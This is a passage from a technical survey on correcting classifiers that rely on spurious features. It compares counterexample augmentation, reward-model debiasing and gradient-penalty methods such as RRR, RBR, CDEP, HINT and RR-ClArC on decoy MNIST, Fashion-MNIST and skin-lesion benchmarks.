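| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
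| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but reduced accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases worked better across edit types, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with the others. The drop in accuracy on other edit types was much milder on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. There, models trained with replaced words beat the unedited baseline on all five types of edit tested, with a gain of almost ten points on changed quantities. The harm therefore depends on the task and on how varied the edits are.

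Editors can also create shortcuts. If many of them contradict a sentence by inserting "not", the word becomes a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He report that the crowd workers' edits to inference data strengthened two existing shortcuts, negation and the number of words the two sentences share. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns of the same risk in automatic editing, for example when a program replaces keywords from an incomplete list.

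Before Joshi and He's paper, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether people identify the right words. They replaced the words people had marked as decisive with random ones before training an SVM. Its accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words reduced accuracy on film reviews by about 10 points but raised it on Yelp by 1.5. This supports the claim that people mark words that stay useful elsewhere, but it doesn't address Joshi and He's objection about the useful words people leave unmarked.

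More varied edits address the objection. Joshi and He found that accuracy on inference examples from another dataset rose with the number of edit types, even when the training set stayed the same size. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, use a language model to make larger and looser changes than a minimal edit allows, and report better sentiment classification than with human edits in some settings. But Kaushik and colleagues found that an SVM trained on human edits was 5 to 16 points more accurate on Amazon reviews than one trained on reviews whose sentiment a program had reversed.

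### Edits that keep the label

Counterexamples avoid the problem Joshi and He describe, because the useful words still appear with the correct label. But someone has to identify the irrelevant words, or mark the relevant ones so that a program can change the rest.

A fixed list of words is sometimes enough to specify which features to correct. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes an earlier method for detecting toxic comments that started from 50 predefined words and added altered copies of the training comments to make the classifier fairer.

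In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) had annotators highlight the words that justified a review's label, then used a language model to replace 5% of the other words with plausible alternatives. Adding seven altered copies of each of 50 training reviews raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.2% on film reviews and from 91.5% to 93.0% on Yelp. Duplicating the 50 reviews the same number of times reduced accuracy on both, so the gain did not come from the larger training set alone.

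Next, annotators checked which words the model relied on, and a program replaced those that did not justify the label. For example, "Soylent Green is a wild movie" became "Gang Orange is a wild movie" and kept its positive label. The method is close to CAIPI but replaces words instead of deleting them. The table compares the resulting training set with others, using RoBERTa throughout. SST-2 is another sentiment dataset.

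| Training data | Film reviews | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 originals | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 100 originals | 88.6% | 78.6% | 80.5% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| 100 originals and 700 counterexamples | 89.9% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 1,707 originals | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| 1,707 originals and their human-edited copies | 92.7% | 70.0% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.5% |

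The counterexamples improved accuracy on all five test sets, but most gains were about a point or less. The largest gain, on Twitter, is also the least certain, because accuracy with 100 originals varied by about six points between runs.

Lu and colleagues emphasise that a few marked reviews can beat the full set of human-edited pairs on other sources. But on Twitter, even 50 unedited reviews did better than the edited pairs, so the small training set explains much of that advantage. The last two rows are more informative about human editing, and there the edited copies changed accuracy on SST-2 and Amazon by 0.2 points or less and reduced it on the other three. This suggests that the benefits Kaushik and colleagues found with older models may not carry over to a stronger one.

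Marking a review took about three minutes, while rewriting one took about five. Lu and colleagues calculate that their method is 28 times more efficient, but most of that gain comes from using 100 reviews instead of 1,707.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose between answers. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, a common model of the person's choice is

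P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Reward models can come to rely on length and style as shortcuts. Longer answers may often win the training comparisons because they are more complete, and the reward model may then give high scores to answers that are merely long.

The reasoning about counterexamples also applies to reward models, but each example is now a pair of answers. If the preferred answer is longer in 80 of 100 pairs, a reward model that uses only length fits the data best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Suppose we then add a copy of every pair that keeps the preference but reverses which answer is longer, for example by padding the shorter answer or condensing the longer one. The longer answer is now preferred in exactly half of the 200 pairs, so the score difference falls to zero.

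Correcting only the pairs in which the longer answer won overshoots. If a developer copies just those 80 pairs, the shorter answer wins in 100 of the resulting 180. The advantage becomes ln(80/100), or about −0.22, so the reward model slightly favours short answers. Copying 60 of the 80 would balance the data.

The edit must also change the difference between the two answers. Adding the same closing paragraph to both can leave r(A) − r(B) unchanged, and then the reward model learns nothing about that paragraph from the copy. If a program pads only the rejected answers, the reward model can learn to penalise the padding text instead of ignoring length. Padding preferred and rejected answers equally often prevents this.

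Pairs also offer a correction that ordinary labels don't. A developer can take two versions of one answer that differ only in style and enter them twice, preferring a different version each time. If d is the difference between their scores, the combined loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + log(1 + eᵈ),

which is lowest at d = 0. The two entries therefore push the scores towards equality, much like the consistency requirement for originals and altered copies, but without a new loss term. The correction still has to compete with the other training pairs, so a few entries may have little effect. It is also wrong if the versions differ in quality. A condensed answer may leave out a necessary step, and a padded one may be harder to read.

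### When a service accepts only examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data. If a vendor offers this as a service but doesn't accept a custom loss, the customer has only query-and-refit access and has to correct the model through the training examples.

The customer can upload counterexamples or edited pairs and, if the service trains on preferences, enter the same pair with opposite preferences. Cost may limit these options if the vendor charges by the amount of text. Adding five copies of every review to a training set of 1,707 makes it six times as large, while adding five copies of only the 200 flagged reviews makes it about 1.6 times as large. The smaller set costs less, but the uncorrected reviews dilute the correction.

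If the service returns only a class and no probability, each LIME query provides less information, because a perturbed copy shows an effect only when the class changes. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score still works for a suspected word because it only counts class changes, and the customer can compare the score before and after fine-tuning.

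## Correction through gradients, and substitutes for them

An owner with gradient access can add a term to the training loss that directly penalizes the model's sensitivity to the flagged feature, so nobody has to edit an image or choose a replacement value. Ross and colleagues did this with input gradients in RRR. Later methods kept the penalty but changed what it measures.

### The RRR loss

Let ŷ(n, k) be the predicted probability of class k for input n, and let y(n, k) be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A is the mask, with a 1 for each flagged feature. RRR minimises

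−Σₙ Σₖ y(n, k) · log ŷ(n, k)
+ λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d [A(n, d) · ∂/∂x(n, d) Σₖ log ŷ(n, k)]²
+ λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first line is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second line penalizes the squared derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input feature, and the mask limits this penalty to flagged features. The last line is weight decay, which discourages large values of the model's parameters θ.

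Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the summed log probabilities because this worked best in practice. In a two-class model, let p be the probability of one class and z its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The derivative of the summed log probabilities is 1 − 2p, which is −0.998 at p = 0.999, so a confident prediction still produces a penalty. However, the terms for the two classes cancel at p = 0.5, so an input exactly on the decision boundary adds nothing to the penalty.

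Choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy can fail because the validation data usually contain the same spurious feature as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. They used a value of 1,000 in most experiments, and changing it by a factor of ten made little difference. A far stronger penalty makes the cross-entropy negligible, and the model then does no better than guessing. Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to a million and kept the one with the best test accuracy. That requires test data without the spurious feature, which the classifier's owner may not have.

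### One training step on a masked image

Consider an image with only two pixels, both of brightness 1. One belongs to the object and the other to a flagged patch. The model's log-odds for the correct class are the sum of the pixels times their weights, which are 1 for the object and 2 for the patch. With λ₁ = 0.02, a learning rate of 1 and no weight decay, a training step works as follows:

1. The model classifies the image. The log-odds are 3, so the correct class has a probability of 0.953 and the cross-entropy is 0.049.
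2. The software differentiates the summed log probabilities with respect to the pixels. For the patch, this gives (1 − 2 × 0.953) × 2, or about −1.81.
3. The mask keeps only the patch's gradient. Squared and multiplied by λ₁, it gives a penalty of 0.066, which is close to the cross-entropy.
4. The software differentiates the whole loss with respect to the weights. The cross-entropy contributes −0.047 for each weight. The penalty contributes 0.013 for the object's weight and 0.079 for the patch's.
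5. Training subtracts these totals from the weights. The object's weight rises to 1.034 and the patch's falls to 1.969.

Without the penalty, both weights would have risen by 0.047. The image is already classified correctly, so training on its label alone would have strengthened the patch rule along with the correct one.

In step 4, training differentiates a derivative. The penalty contains the output's derivative with respect to a pixel, and reducing the penalty requires computing how that derivative changes with each weight. The small contribution to the object's weight is a side effect. The penalty also shrinks when the model becomes less confident, so it slightly affects everything that makes the model confident.

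The steps are the same for a deep network with sixteen flagged pixels, except that the penalty has sixteen squared derivatives. The extra pass through the network slows training. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments with a small convolutional network, RRR took about five times as long as ordinary training. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured an increase of only 73% on VGG-16, a much larger image network, so the overhead depends heavily on the model and the implementation.

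Ross and colleagues also use RRR to look for alternative rules when nobody has flagged any features. They train a model without a mask, flag the features with the largest input gradients, and train again with those features penalised. Repeating this gives several models that rely on different features. An expert must then choose among them, because the procedure penalises whatever the previous model used, including the right features. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of a network trained without patches.

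### What the variants penalise or reward

All the methods in the table add a differentiable term to the loss, so they work only if the user can change the loss and differentiate it. They differ in what the user marks and which models they suit.

| Method | What the added term measures | What the user marks | Model required |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradients | Irrelevant features | Any differentiable model with continuous inputs |
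| RRR-G | Importance at the last convolutional layer | Irrelevant regions | Convolutional network |
| RBR | Input gradients multiplied by a simplified influence function | Irrelevant features | Model with usable second derivatives |
| CDEP | A group of features' contribution to the output | Irrelevant groups of features | Neural network whose layers can all be decomposed |
| HINT | Mismatch between the model's importance map and the user's | Relevant regions | Convolutional network, in the usual version |
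| RR-ClArC | Gradient along a direction inside the network | Which images contain the feature | Neural network with an accessible inner layer |

**RRR-G** moves the penalty from pixels to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses. This layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid that records where a visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of a class's score with respect to that channel, averaged over the grid. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero to produce a map. Schramowski and colleagues penalise the gradients at this layer inside the flagged region, while Friedrich and colleagues define the penalty on the finished map. The two versions can differ because a cell with a large gradient contributes nothing to the map if its channels are inactive.

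The coarse grid is the method's main weakness. For a 224×224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14×14 cells, so a narrow copyright tag may share its cells with a horse's legs. Each cell also draws on a much larger area of the image, so information about the tag can reach cells outside the mask.

Schramowski and colleagues could not make a network trained on ordinary colour photographs of sugar beet leaves fully ignore the agar, whatever settings they tried. The network trained on many wavelengths did learn to ignore it, because healthy and diseased tissue differ at wavelengths that ordinary photographs don't record. A penalty can discourage a network from using a shortcut, but whichever layer is chosen, the data must also contain another feature that the network can use instead.

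**RBR** stands for "Right for Better Reasons", from Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example changed. The influence of a training input x on the parameters θ is

H⁻¹ · ∇ₓ∇_θ L,

where L is the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Shao and colleagues replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix because they are mainly interested in the remaining factor. It describes how the next training step would change if a pixel became slightly lighter or darker. RBR multiplies this factor by the input gradient and penalises the squared product at flagged features.

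Shao and colleagues allow mask values of −1 as well as 0 and 1, and describe −1 as a way to encourage a feature. In the loss as printed, however, the mask is inside the square, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

RBR is hard to run. Minimising the penalty means differentiating second derivatives once more, and Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the penalty to stop training from diverging. In their tests, RBR took more than ten times as long as ordinary training and twice as long as RRR, whereas Shao and colleagues reported nine minutes for RBR and seven for RRR. The penalty's strength is also hard to guess, since Shao and colleagues used values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁸ on different tasks. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied masks marking arbitrary regions, accuracy fell well below that of the uncorrected model.

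*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) finds that existing influence estimates poorly predict the effect of removing an example and retraining, and that an example's influence fades as training continues. RBR's importance maps are therefore not reliable forecasts of what retraining would do. The findings don't show that RBR's corrections fail, because RBR uses a simplified influence function only as a training signal.

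**CDEP**, or contextual decomposition explanation penalization, measures how much a group of features contributes to the output. It splits the output into two parts,

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x),

where β comes from the flagged group and γ from everything else. The calculation carries both parts through the network layer by layer. In a linear layer the split is simple, because each output is a weighted sum and every term belongs to one group or the other. Non-linear layers mix the groups, so each kind needs its own rule for dividing the result. The penalty pushes β towards zero for flagged features.

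Because β measures a patch's contribution to the output rather than the output's slope, CDEP can detect a patch that matters even where the output is locally flat. But Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones. The improvement therefore can't have come mainly from the user's feedback, and they question whether the method works for the reason given. CDEP also needed the most graphics memory of the methods they compared.

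**HINT** (human importance-aware network tuning) rewards a model for attending to the regions users mark as the ones it should use. It adds to the loss the average squared difference between the users' mask and the model's Grad-CAM map. Ross and colleagues had considered rewarding large gradients at relevant features but decided against it, because even a relevant feature's gradient should be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

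HINT gives only weak protection against a small flagged feature. The 4×4 patch in Decoy MNIST covers 16 of 784 pixels, so even a map fully active over the patch adds only about 0.02 to the average. This may help explain why HINT did not correct the network on the decoy version of Fashion MNIST. An owner who knows the relevant region can also use RRR and flag everything outside it. In Ross and colleagues' colour experiment, flagging everything but the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without flags.

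### Penalising a concept inside the network

Pixel masks don't work for features that cover the whole image, such as a change in brightness, because the mask would flag every pixel, including those the model needs. RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, represents the feature as a direction h in the activations of an inner layer. It finds h from images with yes-or-no labels for whether the feature is present, so nobody has to outline the feature in each image.

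If a(x) is the list of activations for image x, and t is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the direction is

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where ā and t̄ are averages over the labelled images. Activations that tend to be higher when the feature is present get positive entries in h. The penalty is then

(∇ₐ f · h)²,

the squared rate at which the output f changes when the activations move along h. The layers up to this point stay frozen during the correction, because otherwise h might no longer represent the same feature. Training has to differentiate only the part of the network after that layer, and it took about 20% longer than ordinary fine-tuning on VGG-16.

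The penalty can apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, so that the network would use them as a shortcut. The correction should stop the network from using a timestamp as evidence for "tench", but the related visual patterns are relevant to "digital clock". Penalising only the tench output keeps those patterns available for "digital clock".

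RR-ClArC depends on a good concept direction. Many researchers find one by training a linear classifier, such as an SVM, to separate images with the feature from images without it, then using the classifier's weights as the direction. Dreyer and colleagues checked such directions in tests where they could add the feature to an image and record how the activations changed. The directions from linear classifiers had a similarity below 60% to the average change, while the direction from the formula above had a similarity above 90%.

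Even an accurate direction for a shortcut can overlap with features the model needs. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Reactive Model Correction*, describe a horse classifier that uses hurdles as a shortcut. Suppressing the direction for "hurdle" also affects "stripes", which the model needs to tell zebras from horses. They therefore suppress a direction only when needed, for example when the model predicts a class known to have the shortcut. This method changes activations at prediction time and needs no retraining, but it requires access to the network's inner layers.

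### A small derivative can hide a large effect

The main objection to gradient penalties is that a model can have a tiny gradient at every training image and still reverse its prediction when the flagged feature changes completely, as in the earlier tanh example. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary.

This can happen inside a network when a sigmoid saturates. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a patch is black (v = 0) or white (v = 1), a hidden unit computes h = σ(20(v − 0.5)), and the model's log-odds are 6h − 3. The log-odds are about +3 for a white patch and −3 for a black one, so changing the patch from white to black lowers the probability from about 95% to 5%.

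At v = 1, however, the hidden unit is nearly flat, so the derivative in the RRR penalty has a magnitude of about 0.005, and its square is about 0.00002. Using log probabilities doesn't help, because the flat part is now inside the model, before the output.

Strengthening the penalty to λ₁ = 1,000 raises its value for this image to 0.024, about half the cross-entropy, which is enough to influence training. But training can also lower the penalty by making the hidden unit steeper. Doubling the unit's slope from 20 to 40 reduces the penalty to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while changing the patch still has the same effect. The penalty alone can therefore push the model further into the flat region instead of reducing its reliance on the patch.

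**A smoother model** makes this escape harder. If the second derivative of the output f with respect to v never exceeds M in size, then a change of δ in the patch satisfies

|f(v + δ) − f(v)| ≤ |f′(v)| · |δ| + ½Mδ².

A small gradient guarantees a small effect only if M is also small. In the example, M is about 230 for the log-odds, so the bound allows the log-odds to change by 115, which is too loose to be useful. Weight decay helps keep M small because steep units need large weights.

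The choice of activation function also matters. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have zero gradient there, although a larger change in the input can still activate the unit. In their smaller networks, Shao and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose gradient is never exactly zero. The gradient can still be extremely small, so softplus only reduces the problem.

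Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, suggests also penalizing second derivatives, which would discourage a model from curving sharply near the training inputs. This penalty would have little effect on the saturated unit, because its second derivative is also close to zero at both patch values.

Some datasets make a flat solution harder to reach. Decoy MNIST has ten patch shades, 25 levels apart, so a network that relied on the shade would have to be flat at all ten and change steeply between them to keep the penalty low. This function is more complicated than a single step between black and white, which may be one reason RRR works well on this dataset. A copyright tag that is either present or absent provides fewer points at which to apply the penalty. An owner can add points by fading the tag to several intermediate strengths, but this requires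 edited images, and avoiding them is one of the main advantages of penalising gradients.

### When gradients are missing

Without gradients, an owner can estimate sensitivity from predictions, compare predictions on original and altered inputs, or train a differentiable copy of the model. Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of correction methods includes none of these substitutes, so it gives no accuracy figures for them to compare with those for RRR or counterexamples, but the resources they require are easy to calculate.

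Replacing the gradient with LIME would be slow. Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for a LIME explanation on Decoy MNIST and 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient. At those speeds, explaining all 60,000 training images once would take nearly 26 hours with LIME and about three seconds with gradients.

**Finite differences** estimate a derivative by making a small change and measuring the response:

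f′(x) ≈ (f(x + ε) − f(x)) / ε.

Estimating derivatives from small changes to the input requires predicted probabilities, since a class label usually won't change. Testing 16 flagged pixels one at a time takes 17 predictions per image, or just over a million for 60,000 images. Moving all 16 at once, each randomly up or down by ε, takes only two predictions per image. On average, the squared change in the output divided by ε² equals the sum of the 16 squared derivatives. The estimate for a single image is noisy, but the noise averages out over many images.

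The size of ε is a compromise. If a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, a very small change produces no visible response. With a larger ε, the difference no longer estimates the derivative, but this can be an advantage when the local derivative is misleading, as on a random forest, where small changes mostly produce differences of exactly zero.

Measuring the penalty is much easier than minimising it. To adjust a model with 100,000 weights by finite differences, an owner must evaluate the loss once for the current weights and once for each changed weight. With two predictions per image, a single training step on 60,000 images requires about 12 billion predictions. The approach is realistic only for a pipeline with a few adjustable settings.

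A user who can only query and refit the classifier can still use the penalty to choose between models. For example, the user could train 20 versions with different numbers of counterexamples and measure each one's sensitivity on 1,000 images. This requires 20 training runs and 40,000 predictions.

**A consistency penalty** compares the model's output on an input x with its output on an altered copy x′:

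λ · (f(x) − f(x′))².

This is the loss-based version of the equality requirement that Yang and colleagues studied. For the changes it includes, it avoids the objection that a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes. In the saturated example, changing the patch from white to black gives a penalty of 0.82 before multiplying by λ, whereas the squared gradient was almost zero. It also works for words, which have no meaningful small changes.

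Each pair requires two predictions. If the model's parameters have gradients, training can minimise the penalty in the usual way, without differentiating a derivative. Without gradients, the owner faces the same slow search as with finite differences. Yang and colleagues' results cover features unrelated to the label, not shortcuts.

Ross and colleagues note that any method that simulates changes requires someone to define a sensible change for each kind of data. The quality of the edits therefore matters as much as it does for counterexamples. A model could avoid the penalty by giving every input the same output, so the loss must also reward correct predictions.

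A user who can only query and refit the model can imitate the penalty if the service accepts probabilities as labels. The user records the model's prediction for the original example and uses it as the label for the altered copy. If that prediction is confident and correct, the copy is almost the same as an ordinary counterexample. The true label is better when the prediction is wrong, so ordinary counterexamples are usually preferable for labelled data.

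**A student model** is a differentiable network trained to reproduce the predictions of the original model, the teacher. This requires one teacher prediction per input, or 60,000 for a dataset the size of MNIST. The owner then has full gradient access to the student and can apply RRR or any of its variants.

The correction changes only the student, so it removes the fault in practice only if the student replaces the teacher. If the owner already has labelled data, it is simpler to train a network on the labels with RRR from the start. A teacher is useful when labels are scarce and it can label a large collection of new inputs, but the student then also trains on the teacher's mistakes. For example, if the teacher labels a sports car with a pasted copyright tag as a "horse", training pushes the student to reproduce that label while the penalty discourages it from using the tag. Hiding the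 tag before querying the teacher would give a more reliable label.

A student is less reliable for explaining a teacher that stays in use. Two models can give the same answers on every available input and still have different gradients, especially if several features predict the label equally well. For example, the student might use the horse's outline where the teacher uses the tag. Querying the teacher on altered copies of the inputs makes such a difference easier to detect, but each copy requires another prediction.

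## Counterexamples and gradient penalties compared

Comparing corrections requires test images on which the flagged feature misleads the model. Decoy datasets provide these by adding patches to images. A network trained on the same images without the patches shows how much accuracy a correction could recover.

The comparisons below mostly use Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which adds the same patches to clothing pictures. Each has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on each. The patches lowered test accuracy from 98.8% to 78.9% on digits and from 89.1% to 58.3% on clothing. Because the patch shades are random at test time, a network that used only the patch would classify about 10% of test images correctly, so even the clothing network had learned something about clothes.

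### A first comparison on clothing pictures

Teso and Kersting also tested RRR in the Decoy Fashion-MNIST experiment described earlier. They used a fully connected network with Ross and colleagues' settings, and a simulated user who flagged every patch completely. The table shows the results as Schramowski and colleagues later reported them.

| | No correction | 1 copy per image | 3 copies | 5 copies | RRR |
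|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Test accuracy | 48% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Three copies per image were enough to match RRR. (Teso and Kersting's figure for five copies rounds to 86%, a negligible difference.) But making three copies of each of the 60,000 images adds 180,000 images to the training set, while RRR adds none.

Every correction lowered training accuracy, because the networks stopped using a feature that predicts the training labels perfectly. An owner whose only test data came from the same source could therefore mistake a successful correction for a failure. Similarly, when Schramowski and colleagues applied RRR on PASCAL VOC, their network's heatmaps no longer highlighted the copyright tag, but test accuracy on the five classes fell from 78% to 73%. If the test photographs also carry tags, part of that drop may come from photographs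 that the network had classified correctly by relying on the tag.

### Six methods on the same patches

Friedrich and colleagues compared counterexamples with five methods that change the loss. They flagged the patch in every training image and, for the counterexamples, added one copy of each image. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs and the time for 50 passes through Decoy MNIST on one graphics card.

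| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 96 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 178 s |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 492 s |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 291 s |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 451 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 286 s |

On digits, every method recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the results there hardly differ. On clothing, counterexamples recovered 29.4 of the 30.8 accuracy points lost, and RRR recovered all of them. The other gradient methods did no better than counterexamples, and three of them did much worse.

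The comparison slightly favours the methods that change the loss. Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on the test images, whereas counterexamples have no such setting to tune. They also tested counterexamples with only one copy per image, and Teso and Kersting's network gained another three points from two more copies.

Counterexamples were the fastest correction, taking about twice as long as ordinary training because they doubled the data. If time grows in proportion to the number of images, five copies per image would take about 500 seconds, as long as RRR. These times exclude finding and flagging the patches, which with LIME could take far longer than the training.

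### The wrong-reason score

Accuracy can't show which part of an image a network uses, so Friedrich and colleagues also introduced a wrong-reason score. As in the earlier comparison of explainers, it is the percentage of pixels in the flagged region that an explainer marks as important. They set the explainer's negative values to zero, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and mark every pixel above the average over all test images. Rescaling discards the values' absolute size, so a patch with very little effect on the output can still get a high score if the other pixels also have little effect.

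A method also scores better when it trains against the explainer used to measure it. RRR penalises input gradients, and its score with input gradients was zero on both decoy datasets. Counterexamples scored 7.3% on digits and 8.1% on clothing. Neither method trained against Grad-CAM or LIME, and their scores were closer with these explainers. On clothing, the Grad-CAM scores were 24.4% for counterexamples and 24.2% for RRR, down from 34.8% without a correction. The LIME scores were 31.1% and 27.4%, down from 57.6%.

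### Incomplete and misplaced masks

Counterexamples did much worse when the mask covered only half of each patch. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each method gained over the uncorrected network.

| Method | Digits, full mask | Digits, half mask | Clothing, full mask | Clothing, half mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +29.4 | +3.4 |
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +31.1 | +24.2 |
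| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | +20.3 | +12.4 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | +29.3 | +16.0 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +18.4 | +16.8 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | −0.1 | +21.0 |

When feedback was incomplete, counterexamples kept only a third of the gain they achieved with correct feedback on digits, and about an eighth on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete feedback as nearly on par with correct feedback for all methods, which fits RRR on digits but not these counterexample results.

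Counterexamples failed here for the reason given earlier: the unflagged half of the patch still reveals the label in every original and every copy.

In principle, a network trained with RRR could also keep relying on the unflagged half of the patch, because the penalty ignores unflagged pixels. The network's convolutional design probably made this difficult. A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so a filter that responds to grey in one half of the patch also responds to it in the other. Reducing the gradient in the flagged half therefore tends to reduce it in the unflagged half as well. A linear model with a separate weight for each pixel has no such link, so a half mask could defeat RRR too, though Friedrich and colleagues did not test this.

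On clothing, half masks raised HINT's accuracy by 21 points, while full masks had no effect. More complete information should not remove the whole gain, so HINT's training was probably unstable. The large difference in the best penalty strength, which was 1,000 on digits and 0.1 on clothing, also suggests instability.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks over an irrelevant strip at the top or bottom of the image. Counterexamples changed accuracy by +0.3 points on digits and −1.2 on clothing, both well within the variation between runs. A user who flags a harmless region by mistake therefore wastes effort but does little damage to accuracy. RRR was almost as safe, with changes of +3.3 and +1.4 points.

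With an empty mask, the copies are plain duplicates, so this run serves as the control for longer training suggested earlier. Accuracy changed by +0.2 points on digits and −0.4 on clothing, so the gains from correct masks must come from the edits rather than the extra training.

### Fewer corrections, and models already trained

Flagging 60,000 images is unrealistic, so Friedrich and colleagues also flagged random subsets of different sizes. RRR needed a few dozen flagged images, roughly one in a thousand, to overcome the patches. Counterexamples needed considerably more flagged images than RRR, and the most of any method tested.

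Dilution explains much of this, and giving the copies extra weight could offset it. Friedrich and colleagues set the strength of the RRR penalty to 10 on digits and 100 on clothing, but report no test with weighted copies. Their result therefore shows that adding unweighted counterexamples is an inefficient way to use flags. No one has measured how much weighting would close the gap.

In another experiment, they trained each network for 50 passes without a correction, so that it came to rely on the patches, and then introduced the correction. Counterexamples, RRR, RRR-G and HINT restored test accuracy, but RBR and CDEP did not. RRR's accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, probably because its penalty starts out very large in a network that already relies on the patches. Counterexamples can therefore repair a trained network without retraining it from scratch, which matters to a customer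 who can only fine-tune a vendor's model.

### Skin images with coloured patches

None of these gains in accuracy carried over to ISIC19, a set of about 21,000 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside some of the benign lesions, so a network can use a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Friedrich and colleagues used VGG16, a much larger network than the one for the decoy datasets. They tested it on two sets that had the same malignant images but differed in whether the benign images had patches.

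| Method | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Score, input gradients | Score, Grad-CAM | Score, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 93.0% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Counterexamples | 87.5% | 92.6% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |
| RRR | 88.1% | 94.2% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| RRR-G | 88.4% | 92.3% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| RBR | 80.3% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
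| CDEP | 87.9% | 92.3% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
| HINT | 87.7% | 92.8% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |

No method improved accuracy on the images without patches. Five of the 54 wrong-reason scores rose, although Friedrich and colleagues state in the caption that the scores fell for all methods on all datasets, even ISIC19. One of the five was the Grad-CAM score for counterexamples on ISIC19, which rose from 35.2% to 36.6%. With the other two explainers, the counterexamples' scores fell by 0.5 and 2.1 points, so this correction hardly changed the explanations.

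The way the researchers made the copies may explain the failure. They replaced the flagged pixels with random values, but on ISIC19 only benign images have patches, so every copy with a randomised patch is also labelled "benign". No training image contradicts the rule that a patch means "benign", and the classifier could learn to treat the random pixels as a second sign of that label. Pasting patches onto malignant images would address this. Plumb and colleagues' SPIRE, which adds the feature to some images and removes it from others, improved results on skin images with stickers.

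The gradient methods changed the explanations more than the predictions. RRR-G reduced its own Grad-CAM score to 0.9%, but the network was still 3.9 points more accurate with patches than without, down from 4.6 before the correction. With RRR the difference grew to 6.1 points. A lower score on the explainer that a method penalises is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the patch, although Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the methods work even when accuracy does not improve.

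The difference in accuracy doesn't isolate reliance on the patches either. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) suggests that benign lesions with patches may be easier to classify because their photographs are consistently at a smaller scale. If so, a network that ignored the patches could still classify those lesions more accurately.

### People and backgrounds

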